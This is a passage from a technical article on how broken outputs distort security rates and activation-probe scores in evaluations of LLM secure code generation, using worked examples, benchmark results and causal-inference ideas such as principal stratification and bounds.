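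CodeQL passed nearly 100% of the programs on both sets, with or without a hardening method. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it caught only 2 of 21 vulnerable programs. They therefore counted a program as secure only if three static analyzers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) all found nothing.

PromSec's results on BigCodeBench show what the labelling rules do to a real comparison. The paper gives the share of working programs and the joint rate, and the other two columns follow from them:

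| Model | Working | Broken count as insecure (joint rate) | Broken excluded | Broken count as secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.8% | 32.2% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 with PromSec | 31.7% | 24.5% | 77% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 37.7% | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 46.2% | 35.6% | 77% | 89% |

PromSec makes both models look considerably safer if broken programs are counted as secure or excluded, and less safe if they are counted as insecure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that the fall in the joint rate is statistically significant for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4o. On the harder SecCodePLT+ tasks, even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of tasks, and few of the methods changed the joint rate significantly. When so few programs work, there is little room for a difference in the joint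 rate to show.

Dai and colleagues find the joint rate too strict, since a program that fails one test out of ten may need only a small fix. Their alternative, SAFE, gives partial credit. If an analyzer flags a program, it scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on *p*, the share of unit tests it passes:

```
score = (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)
```

The SAFE score gives partial credit to functionally wrong code. A program without findings scores 1 if it passes every test and 0.38 if it passes half. This grading can also change the direction of a result. With PromSec, GPT-4o's joint rate on SecCodePLT+ fell from 4.0% to 3.5% while its SAFE score rose from 0.107 to 0.123, though neither change was statistically significant. Programs can also get partial credit for passing some tests by doing very little, such as a function that correctly rejects bad input and then stops.

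The researchers compared each working program with the hardened model's answer to the same task and counted how often the new answer was broken but free of findings. On BigCodeBench, the median across 21 combinations of model and method was 56% for working programs that had been secure and 14% for those that had been insecure. The 14% excludes insecure programs that broke but kept their flaw, because those still have a finding, so the two figures do not mean that hardening mainly breaks secure code.

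Dai and colleagues report that SafeCoder made up to 84% of originally functional programs non-functional and constrained decoding up to 80%, but the 80% figure is less reliable. The 84% comes from Mistral and appears to rest on about 70 programs. The 80% comes from StarCoder 1B's working but insecure programs, where the three methods tested have rates of 0%, 40% and 80%. Because these rates are all multiples of 20%, the group was probably very small, perhaps only five programs.

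In one example, the task is to create a number of text files in a directory, write a random digit into each, and move back to the start of each file. DeepSeek-Coder's original function did this and passed all the tests, but it didn't check the directory name it was given, which allows path traversal. With constrained decoding, the same model wrote the imports and the function's first line but none of the code that creates or writes files, so the vulnerability was gone but the function no longer did the task.

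The researchers then read all the cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's insecure working programs on BigCodeBench had become broken ones without findings:

| Method | Cases | Vulnerable code removed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | Nonsense text, a missed vulnerability, incomplete code |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | A missed vulnerability, incomplete code |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 68% | Code for a different task, nonsense text, a missed vulnerability, incomplete code |
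| PromSec | 63 | 92% | Code for a different task |

The hardened model left out the vulnerable code in 143 of the 183 cases. Some of the output was nonsense text, including the word "task" repeated over and over. In a quarter of SafeCoder's cases, the vulnerability was still in the code, but none of the three analyzers flagged it.

Whether such deletions raise the reported security rate depends on how broken programs are labeled. Suppose a hardening method empties 140 of model A's 280 insecure programs and changes nothing else. The model still writes 420 secure working programs, so its joint rate stays at 42%. If broken programs count as secure, its security rate rises from 72% to 86%. If they are excluded, it rises from 60% to 75%, because the 420 secure programs are now divided by 560 working programs instead of 700.

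## Why leaving broken outputs out is not neutral

A method that deletes vulnerable code raises the conditional secure rate by removing insecure programs from the count. The rate can also rise when a method breaks secure and insecure programs alike, if it breaks more of them on some tasks than on others. Both effects are *selection bias*, in which the cases left in the data differ systematically from those that dropped out.

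Suppose half of model A's 1,000 outputs answer easy tasks and half answer hard ones. On the easy tasks, a larger share of the model's code works, and a larger share of that working code is secure. A new system prompt then breaks 200 more of the working programs on hard tasks, and it breaks the same share of secure programs as insecure ones.

| Outputs | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
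|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, before and after | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Hard tasks, before | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| Hard tasks, after | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| All tasks, before | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| All tasks, after | 500 | 372 | 74.4% |

The conditional secure rate rises by 14 points, although no program has become safer and the model now writes 48 fewer secure ones. The joint rate falls from 42% to 37.2%. If the prompt had instead broken 200 working programs at random, about 120 of them would have been secure, leaving about 300 secure programs out of 500, and the conditional rate would have stayed at 60%. Excluding broken programs is harmless only when, as in this second case, breakage is unrelated to security.

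A formula separates the two influences on the rate. For each task, let *w* be the share of outputs that work and *s* the share of working outputs that are secure. If every task has the same number of outputs, then:

```
conditional secure rate = average(s) + covariance(w, s) / average(w)
```

The covariance is positive if the code usually works on the same tasks where working code is usually secure. In the example, the average of *s* is 52% both before and after the new prompt. The second term grows from 8 points to 22.4, which accounts for the whole rise.

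### Whether harder tasks give less secure code

The example assumes that hard tasks lead to both broken and insecure code. Comparisons between programming languages give some support for this. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, for 27 of the 32 models they tested, working programs were insecure more often in C than in the other four languages, excluding a group of memory-safety tasks. C still had the highest rate of insecure programs when they compared only the 15 weaknesses that all five languages cover. Far more of the code CodeLlama 70B wrote was also broken in C than in Python.

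*BaxBench* reports that models score lower on scenarios with longer specifications and write fewer applications that are both correct and secure in less popular frameworks. This is weaker evidence, because the number of such applications falls whenever fewer applications work, even if the working ones are just as secure.

There are also clear exceptions. Log injection and HTTP response splitting remain in almost all working code from almost every model, although the secure version needs just one more step, removing line breaks. The memory-safety tasks in C have the lowest vulnerability rate of all. Researchers therefore have to check how breakage and security are related in their own data.

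### Conditional rates that rise as programs break

Real experiments show the same pattern as the example. Al Mamun and Uddin tested CodeGuarder, a method that looks up vulnerable code, corrected code and explanations of vulnerabilities, and adds them to the prompt. The table compares it with a plain prompt on CWEval. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Working | Joint rate | Secure share of working |
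|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 70.9% → 61.0% | 49.9% → 53.1% | 70% → 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.1% → 63.2% | 53.6% → 59.3% | 72% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.4% → 54.3% | 48.6% → 43.0% | 69% → 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.5% → 62.0% | 54.6% → 52.1% | 71% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% → 72.8% | 81.2% → 69.6% | 96% → 96% |

With CodeGuarder, Qwen3-Coder-30B's conditional secure rate rises by 13 points, but its joint rate falls by 2.5 points. The share of outputs that work but are insecure drops from 21.9% to 9.9%. CodeGuarder could have produced these changes without making any program safer, by breaking insecure programs that made up 12% of all outputs and secure programs that made up 2.5%. It may well have fixed some programs too, but we can't tell from the totals.

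Breakage alone cannot explain the results for Gemma and GPT-OSS. A method that only breaks programs cannot raise the joint rate, so some tasks must have gained a secure, working answer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the conditional rate barely changes because CodeGuarder broke nearly equal proportions of secure and insecure programs.

A smaller experiment illustrates how hard it is to tell the direction of the bias. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Claude models security requirements before they wrote backend applications for 28 scenarios from *BaxBench*. The requirements were selected automatically from the task text.

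| Run | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, FastAPI | 23 → 18 | 16 → 15 | 70% → 83% |
| Coding agent, Flask | 24 → 19 | 18 → 16 | 75% → 84% |
| Single model call, FastAPI | 26 → 21 | 17 → 18 | 65% → 86% |

Farinha treats the last column as only descriptive, because each percentage covers a different set of scenarios. In the single-call run, adding the requirements made the model fail six scenarios that it had passed without them. Two of the new failures were ordinary coding errors, but in the other four the application was stricter than the task required. One would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret, and another accepted only passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`. Applications that fail for such reasons may well be more secure than average. If they are, leaving them out makes the requirements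 look less effective than they were.

### Outcomes that do not exist

Medical statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*. If a trial measures patients' quality of life after two years, patients who died before then have no score. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that these scores are undefined rather than missing, and that comparing only the survivors is generally wrong.

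Rubin gives an invented example with four groups of patients:

| Share of patients | Survive | Score with the drug | Score without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Either way | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | Only with the drug | 600 | None |
| 20% | Only without the drug | None | 800 |
| 20% | Neither way | None | None |

The drug raises the quality-of-life score by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it, the only group with a score either way. But a trial would find an average score of 700 among survivors who took the drug and 750 among those who did not, so the drug would seem to reduce quality of life by 50 points. This is because the drug keeps alive many patients in poor health, who lower the treated average.

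*Principal stratification* avoids this by grouping patients according to what would happen to them under each treatment. The effect among those who would survive either way is the *survivor average causal effect*. For code, working corresponds to survival, and security corresponds to quality of life. According to *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026), researchers often assume that some factors influence both survival and the outcome. Task difficulty is such a factor in model A's results.

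For model A, 500 programs work both before and after the new prompt, 450 on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones. If the 50 are typical of the hard tasks, 372 of the 500 are secure before the change and 372 after it. The effect among these 500 programs is therefore zero, which is correct, whereas the ordinary comparison gives a gain of 14.4 points.

A well-known weakness of the method is that we can't identify the patients who would survive with or without the drug, because nobody can observe the same patient both ways. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that this group may be small or empty, and that estimates for it rest on assumptions no experiment can test.

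Code is easier to study in this respect, because researchers can give a model the same task with and without a security method. In Farinha's single-call run, every security test finished in both conditions for 17 scenarios. The code was insecure only without the requirements in four of these scenarios, and there were none where it was insecure only with them. This suggests a real improvement, but four scenarios are too few for statistical significance (p = 0.125).

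Paired results can also show harm that an average hides. Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to programs written by DeepSeek-Coder. Of the SecCodePLT+ programs that worked and were secure beforehand, 24% still worked afterwards but had become insecure. The percentages suggest this was about 10 of 41 programs.

Chance still affects paired comparisons, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. With many samples per task, researchers can instead calculate the share of working programs that are secure for each task, then average over the tasks that have working programs in both conditions. They can also group tasks by difficulty, measured by the unmodified model's pass rate. Rubin recommends the equivalent for trials, using measurements taken before treatment that can help predict who will survive.

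The joint rate avoids the problem differently, by giving every output a value. The counterpart in trials is a composite outcome that counts death as a bad result. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes the effect on such an outcome as well defined but notes that it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the original outcome.

### The range of possible security rates

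Researchers who do not want to assume anything about the broken programs can report a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how to do this for missing data. The lowest possible rate assumes the worst about every missing case and the highest assumes the best:

```
joint rate  ≤  security rate  ≤  joint rate + share of broken outputs
```

For model A's original outputs, the bounds are 42% and 72%, the same as under the two extreme labelling rules. More samples will not narrow this range. After the new prompt, the bounds are 37.2% and 87.2%, so security could have fallen by as much as 34.8 percentage points or risen by as much as 45.2.

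Extra assumptions narrow the range or reduce it to a single figure:

| Assumption about the 300 broken programs | Security rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42–72% |
| The 30 that an analyzer flagged are insecure | 42–69% |
| They are no more secure than the working ones | 42–60% |
| They are as secure as working programs on tasks of the same difficulty | 52% |
| They are as secure as working programs overall | 60% |

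Researchers make the assumption in the last row if they exclude broken programs and then describe the result as the security rate of all the model's code. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments, and proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

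Such ranges are narrow for strong models. A wide range for a weaker model accurately reflects how little we can infer about the other programs from the working ones. The usual objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran tried the idea for surveys and abandoned it for this reason, and that the bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, as they do here.

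The range also makes sense only if each broken program has a security status that the tools failed to find. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes *censoring*, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it, from *truncation*, where there is no outcome. If security status is defined by what the text contains, the missing-bracket version of `find_user` is a case of censoring, because the flawed line is there but a strict parser cannot reach it. The cut-off version is a case of truncation, because the model never wrote the query.

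If security is undefined for all broken code, there is no true rate between 42% and 72%, and the two figures result from different conventions for handling broken code. They can still bound the share of programs that would be secure if someone repaired all the broken ones, but that share depends on who does the repairs.

If only some broken programs lack a security status, the bounds should include the broken programs that have one. Suppose 60 of model A's 300 broken programs contain the line that decides their security, and the other 240 stop too early or never attempt the task. The rate then covers 760 programs, and the bounds are 420/760 and 480/760, or 55% and 63%. The other 240 programs need a separate count.

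### Two measures of progress in the longitudinal study

The 32-model comparison by Santos de Moura and colleagues traces seven model families through three generations on CWEval. It reports two measures of insecurity from an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, the conditional vulnerability rate and the *functionality-security gap*, which is the share of all outputs that work but are insecure. Because the comparison has 100 samples for every task, dividing a model's gap by its share of working outputs (`func@1`) gives its overall conditional vulnerability rate.

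Google's flagships show how far the two measures can diverge. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, `func@1` rose from 0.69 to 0.94. The gap ended at 0.28, and the study's statistical model puts the change since the first generation at −0.027, which is not significant. The first gap was therefore about 0.307. The other figures in this table are calculations from these numbers:

| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
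|---|---|---|
| Working | 69% | 94% |
| Working but insecure (gap) | 31% | 28% |
| Joint rate | 38% | 66% |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 44% | 30% |
| Bounds on the security rate | 38–69% | 66–72% |

The conditional rate fell by about a third between Google's older and newer models. The gap stayed nearly constant because the newer model writes many more working programs, each less likely to be insecure. A reader who saw only the gap would conclude that Google's models made almost no progress on security.

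Selection probably does not explain this improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs include solutions to tasks the older model failed. If those tasks are harder and lead to less secure code, the conditional rate understates the improvement. The bounds support the same conclusion without that assumption, since they overlap by only about 3 points.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that newer models become safer in proportion to their capability only if security grows faster than functionality, and they name Google as a case where this did not happen. They are right about Google if the measure is the gap between functionality and security, but by the conditional rate, Google's models did become safer relative to the amount of working code they write.

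The same issue affects their comparison of GLM 4.7 with its smaller version, GLM 4.7 Flash. The two have almost the same gap, and the researchers describe the smaller model as weaker overall but not less secure. But the smaller model writes fewer working programs, so the same gap means a higher conditional vulnerability rate. For example, a 20-point gap is 22% of the working programs if 90% of outputs work, and 29% if 70% do.

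The conditional rate has its own gap when the study breaks the results down by weakness. Some models produced no working program for some CWEs, so there is nothing to divide by, and the chart marks these cells as undefined. An undefined cell means that the model failed every task for that weakness, but readers can easily mistake it for a harmless blank. Several CWEs have only one or two tasks in CWEval, so a cell can also depend on very few working programs. The researchers say that none of their claims rests on such cells.

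Undefined cells can also make progress look like a decline. Suppose a model always solves nine tasks, with 20% of its answers insecure, and never solves a tenth. Its conditional vulnerability rate is 20%. If the next version is equally secure on those nine tasks but also solves the tenth, always insecurely, the rate rises to 28%, although the only change is that insecure programs have replaced broken ones on the tenth task. To compare the versions fairly, researchers should calculate the rate on the nine shared tasks and report the tenth separately.

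### Where many outputs still break

The strongest models now break few programs on short tasks, so leaving out the broken ones can skew the results less. Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 breaks about 7% of its CWEval programs when it works within the repair system SecGent.

Breakage stays higher when tasks are larger, when prompts stress security or when tests are strict. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original *BaxBench* evaluation of 2025, failed the functional tests on about 40% of the backend tasks. In Farinha's newer runs, the coding agent failed on 4 or 5 of 28 scenarios without the security requirements and on 9 or 10 with them. The same agent passed every functional test on only 25 of 59 short Python tasks from *DualGauge*, although it passed 70% of the individual tests. Some of those tests require values that the task doesn't specify, so the benchmark causes part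 of this breakage.

The smaller open models that researchers can probe also produce more broken code. A probe trained only on their working outputs is therefore affected by which outputs were left out.

### When the conditional rate is the right measure

The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security test. A developer who relied only on functional tests would accept these programs. In Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, the rate was 29.2% for programs that four open-weight models wrote from a plain prompt.

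For this purpose, leaving out broken programs does not bias the result, because the question concerns only the code that passes. If a company tests model A's programs once and ships every one that works, 60% of its shipped programs are secure before the new prompt and 74.4% after it. Both figures are correct, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the prompt made the model write safer code, or that its whole product is now safer. It has lost 200 programs for hard tasks, which someone still has to write.

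The answer changes if the company asks the model again whenever a program fails. Suppose every hard task has the same chance of success on each attempt. The company eventually gets a working program for each of the 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and 52% of these programs are secure, with or without the new prompt. The prompt only raises the average number of attempts per hard task from two to ten.

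## How broken outputs enter a probe's score

A probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If a labelling rule puts every broken program in the same class, the probe can do fairly well just by recognising broken code. A reader who sees only the label "secure" will then think the probe detects vulnerabilities. This effect can be large. Of Model A's original 1,000 programs, 420 work and are secure, 280 work and are insecure, and 300 are broken.

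### Class balance

The labelling rule determines how common each class is, and therefore how well a probe does if it always guesses the larger class.

| Rule for broken outputs | Labelled insecure | Insecure share | Accuracy of always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as secure | 280 of 1,000 | 28% | 72% |
| Count as insecure | 580 of 1,000 | 58% | 58% |
| Excluded | 280 of 700 | 40% | 60% |

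A probe with 70% accuracy is worse than a constant guess under the first rule, but 12 points better under the second and 10 points better under the third. Raw accuracies are therefore not comparable between studies that use different rules.

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents OPENIA, a probe that predicts whether generated code will pass its functional tests. In one experiment, models wrote functions for existing software projects. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B failed on 75% of its attempts, so calling every program incorrect would have been about 75% accurate. OPENIA's accuracy was also 75%. A competing method, LLM-Check, reached 74%, and its other published scores match those of a method that calls every program incorrect. OPENIA had learned more than that, which shows in its F1 score but not in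 its accuracy. F1 gives some credit for finding the rarer class, and OPENIA scored 0.73 against LLM-Check's 0.63.

The AUC avoids this problem because it compares one program from each class, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the class balance. Researchers can also train and test on equal numbers from each class. But neither method changes the mix of programs within each class. If broken programs count as insecure, they make up 52% of model A's insecure class, and about 52% of a random sample from that class will be broken.

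### The AUC of a probe that knows nothing about security

Suppose the positive class is "working and secure", and everything else is negative. A probe has no information about security, but it tends to give working programs higher scores than broken ones. Its AUC depends on how it ranks a positive program against each of the two kinds of negative program:

- In 280 of 580 cases, the negative program works but is insecure. The probe can't tell it from a secure one, so it ranks the pair correctly half the time.
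- In the other 300 cases, the negative program is broken. The probe ranks the pair correctly as often as it can tell working code from broken code.

If *b* is the broken share of the negatives and *a* is the probe's AUC for telling working code from broken code, then:

```
AUC = b × a + (1 − b) × 0.5
```

For model A, *b* is 300/580, or 0.52. A probe that recognises broken code perfectly (*a* = 1) gets an AUC of 0.76 on the "security" label, and its accuracy can reach 72%, compared with 58% for always guessing the same label. With *a* = 0.8, the AUC is 0.66. Both AUCs lie between the 0.584 that Sternfeld and colleagues measured for weak DSA keys and the 0.780 they measured for SQL injection. If the probe recognises only the 100 programs that do not parse, *a* is 0.67 and the AUC is still 0.59.

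The effect is larger when a model writes more broken code. On CWEval's unaltered C tasks, CodeLlama 70B wrote working code 15% of the time and working, secure code 10% of the time, so broken programs made up 94% of the negatives. For Python, the figures were 76% and 40%, and broken programs made up 40% of the negatives. A probe with *a* = 0.8 and no information about security would get an AUC of 0.78 for C and 0.62 for Python. A researcher might conclude that the model represents security more clearly in C, even though the gap comes only from the larger share of broken programs among the C negatives.

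For a probe that may detect insecure code, the 0.5 in the formula becomes *s*, its AUC for separating secure from insecure working programs. *a* is then the chance that a working, secure program scores above a broken one. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.70 on model A's programs, and *a* is 0.85. Solving for *s* gives 0.54, so nearly all of the probe's success comes from detecting broken code.

This calculation requires a record of which programs work, and a program's security should not affect that record. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses a language model to judge correctness, ignoring security failures, so that its correctness and security labels measure different failures.

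### The same signal with the opposite sign

If broken programs count as secure and the probe's task is to detect insecure code, the positives are the 280 insecure working programs. Of the 720 negatives, 300 are broken, so *b* is 0.42. A probe that scores working code above broken code, but does no better than chance at separating insecure working code from secure working code, now has an AUC of 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.5, or 0.71.

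The probe looks useful whether broken code is labeled insecure or secure, but its scores have opposite meanings under the two rules. Signs that the code works are evidence of security under the first rule and evidence of a vulnerability under the second.

The training of a simple probe shows where the reversal comes from. The *mean-difference* method takes the average activations of one class and subtracts the average of the other. The result is a direction, and a program's score depends on how far its activations lie along it. As Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, the method retains every property that differs systematically between the classes, including ones the researcher did not intend to measure. Let S, I and B be the average activations of model A's secure working, insecure working and broken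 programs. The direction from insecure to secure is then:

```
broken count as insecure:  0.48 × (S − I) + 0.52 × (S − B)
broken count as secure:    0.58 × (S − I) + 0.42 × (B − I)
```

The first term in each line is the difference the researcher wants, between secure and insecure code. The second term is mostly the difference between working and broken code, and it points towards working code in the first line and towards broken code in the second.

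Researchers can test this by training a probe under one labeling rule, then scoring the same programs against the other rule's labels without retraining. The table shows the expected results for model A if a high score always means "secure".

| What the probe detects | AUC, broken count as insecure | AUC, broken count as secure | AUC, working programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether code works, perfectly | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
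| Only security, with some errors | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Both, perfectly | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the probe's scores for broken programs are assumed to have the same distribution as its scores for a random sample of working ones. In the third row, secure working programs score highest and broken ones lowest.

The test is useful because the two explanations for a good score predict opposite results. If the AUC falls well below 0.5 when the labels change, the probe relies mainly on whether the code works, but if it stays high, the probe must be using something else. A fall to just above 0.5 is harder to interpret, because even a perfect detector of both properties falls to 0.58. In that case, the last column shows which explanation is right, provided the data include enough working programs of both kinds.

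*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematics and factual questions. A model usually considers its correct answers correct, so a probe trained on correctness may instead detect the model's opinion of its own answer. Lu selected cases where the model misjudged its own answer. The probes often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, so they were detecting the model's opinion.

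Retraining probes on randomly shuffled labels, a more common check, can't detect the problem. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses this check to make sure that its probes find information in the activations and do not merely memorise the examples. A probe that detects only broken code would pass, with an AUC of about 0.5 on the shuffled labels and up to 0.76 on the real ones. The check shows that the probe has found a real signal, but that signal could be anything that correlates with the label.

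### Random errors in the labels

Researchers may be tempted to treat a few hundred badly labelled programs as noise, which would make the reported AUC too low if anything. This is true of random errors. Suppose a share *p* of the programs labelled positive are really negative, a share *q* of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores. Then:

```
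measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − p − q) × (true AUC − 0.5)
```

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, while a true AUC of 0.50 is still measured as 0.50. Random errors in the training labels also tend to make the probe itself worse, especially if there are few examples.

There is little experimental support for this. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether models would solve mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUC was 0.84 when the label came from one deterministic answer and 0.76 when it came from a majority vote over five randomly sampled ones. They suggest that the deterministic label is less noisy. But the AUC was almost the same under both labels for another model, and much higher with the majority vote for a third.

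Broken outputs can raise the AUC in this way only if the labelling rule puts them all in the same class and the probe can recognise them. Suppose a researcher instead labelled each broken program at random, with a 60% chance of secure and a 40% chance of insecure, to match the working programs. Both classes would then be about 30% broken, and a probe that detects only broken code would have an AUC of 0.5. The labels on the 300 broken programs would be worthless, but they could not inflate the probe's score.

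### Whether activations show that code will fail

The argument depends on *a*, so it matters how well probes can distinguish working code from broken code. Several studies have trained probes to do this.

Bui and colleagues had five open models with up to 13 billion parameters write ten programs for each task. They then trained OPENIA, a small neural network, to predict from the activations at the last token of the reply whether the code would pass its tests. On short, self-contained tasks, its accuracy was 73–79%. The training and test data came from different tasks, so the probe could not have memorized which tasks the model had failed. Classifiers trained on the text of the finished programs did worse for every model, which suggests that the activations contain information that these classifiers could not extract from the text. When the test tasks came from a different benchmark, OPENIA's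 accuracy fell to 56–69%.

OPENIA does not depend on obviously broken code. For CodeLlama 7B on the HumanEval exercises, 825 of the 996 failed programs ran but failed a test's check of the result, and OPENIA detected these about as well as failed programs in general. It did slightly better on programs that timed out or used undefined names, and worst on those that read past the end of a list, an error that often appears only with certain inputs.

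*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports a probe AUC of up to 0.90 on tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Klassert puts code that does not run and code that does the wrong thing in a single failure class, so the probe separates nearly the same groups as *a* does.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They used pairs of correct and incorrect programs to find a direction in the activations, then used that direction to choose the correct program from four candidates. On BigCodeBench, they chose correctly in 50–56% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing. But the correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution, and language models wrote the three incorrect ones, so the direction may have captured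 differences in style.

Two of the study's other results make this more plausible. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability found the correct one in only 5–6% of cases. This is far below guessing, which means that the model systematically assigned lower probabilities to the reference solutions than to other candidates. In a second experiment, the model itself wrote all ten candidates, so authorship could not reveal which ones were correct. The direction from BigCodeBench then ranked a correct program first slightly less often than a random choice did, for all four models. On HumanEval the results were mixed, with a large gain over a random choice for Qwen and a loss for OpenCoder.

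The follow-up study by Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove such differences by creating each incorrect program from the correct one with a single fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction identified the correct program in 83% of new pairs of this kind, but in only 20% of cases with the benchmark's usual four candidates. A probe that works on one kind of broken code may therefore fail on another, so researchers have to measure *a* on their own study's outputs rather than take it from another paper.

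Some probes predict failure before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3-4B at the last token of the prompt for 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model then wrote one program per task, and 40% passed. The probe predicted which programs would pass with an AUC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random train/test splits. Di Cicco chose the probe's layer using only the training tasks, so the choice could not inflate the result.

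Prompt length was an obvious alternative explanation, since it alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. To remove its effect, Di Cicco fitted a line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 activations, subtracted the line's prediction and trained the probe on what was left. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842. With *a* = 0.84, a probe on model A's joint label would have an AUC of 0.68 without any information about security.

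### Simple cues in broken outputs

A probe can detect that a program is broken without analysing what the program does. The cues it can use depend on where the researcher reads the activations. Activations at the last token of the prompt can reflect only the prompt and whatever the model has already computed about its answer, while those at the end of the reply can also reflect everything the model wrote.

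Length is the simplest cue. Refusals and comment-only replies are often much shorter than programs, and replies that repeat themselves are much longer. The ending is another cue, because a cut-off reply can stop in the middle of an expression, while a complete one usually ends with the end of a function, a closing code fence or an explanation. A probe that reads the last token can detect this difference without any information about the rest of the code.

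Truncation can also affect a probe that reads only the prompt. Di Cicco limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so a solution that needed more would fail however good it was. A probe could then predict some failures by detecting tasks that need long programs. The correction for prompt length does not fully remove this cue, because a short prompt can require a long program.

Repetition is easiest to detect if researchers average the activations over the whole reply. Dai and colleagues found nonsense outputs in which the model wrote the word "task" over and over, and that one word would dominate the average.

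*Refusal wording* is a particular problem for security labels because models sometimes refuse for security reasons, as Llama2-7B did in the study by Shahid and colleagues. If refusals count as secure, a probe can learn that phrases such as "I cannot help" indicate secure code. If they count as insecure, it can learn that warnings about security risks indicate a vulnerability.

Probes can still predict whether code is correct after the crudest failures are removed. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) discarded replies without code, duplicates, and programs that were too long to fit into a later prompt with their task. Their probes, applied at the last token of the remaining code, predicted whether it would pass the tests, with an AUC of 0.895 for Qwen3-Coder 30B and 0.864 for gpt-oss 20B.

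### Task difficulty

Task difficulty is the hardest cue to remove, because a probe can often estimate it from the prompt alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would solve a LiveCodeBench problem in at least one of five attempts. A probe on the activations before the answer had an AUC of 0.91, but a simple predictor that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.86. For a DeepSeek model, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81.

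Campos and colleagues measured how much of a probe's success comes from the task. They generated ten programs per problem and calculated the AUC in two ways. The pooled AUC compares all passing programs with all failing ones. The within-problem AUC compares only programs for the same problem, so difficulty can't help. These are the results when the probe is tested on the programming language it was trained on:

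| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

At the end of the prompt, the within-problem AUC is close to 0.5 for both models, as expected, because all ten programs for a problem share the same prompt. For Qwen3-Coder, applying the probe at the end of the code barely raises the pooled AUC, so the probe mostly recognises problems that the model tends to fail. For gpt-oss, the activations at the end of the code also contain a lot of information about the individual program, but the within-problem AUC falls to 0.623 when the programming language changes.

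Difficulty matters for security probes even if researchers exclude all broken programs. In the earlier example, model A's working code was secure 80% of the time on easy tasks but only 24% of the time on hard ones. Suppose a probe gives every program for an easy task a high score and every program for a hard task a low one, without using anything else. Its AUC for recognising secure code is:

| Rule for broken outputs | AUC |
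|---|---|
| Count as insecure | 0.81 |
| Excluded | 0.77 |
| Count as secure | 0.62 |

Excluding broken outputs leaves 420 secure programs, 360 of them from easy tasks, and 280 insecure programs, 190 of them from hard tasks, so difficulty alone separates the classes fairly well. The sign-reversal test does not detect this because the AUC stays above 0.5 under all three rules. The test can show that a probe relies on whether code works, but a probe that passes may still rely on difficulty.

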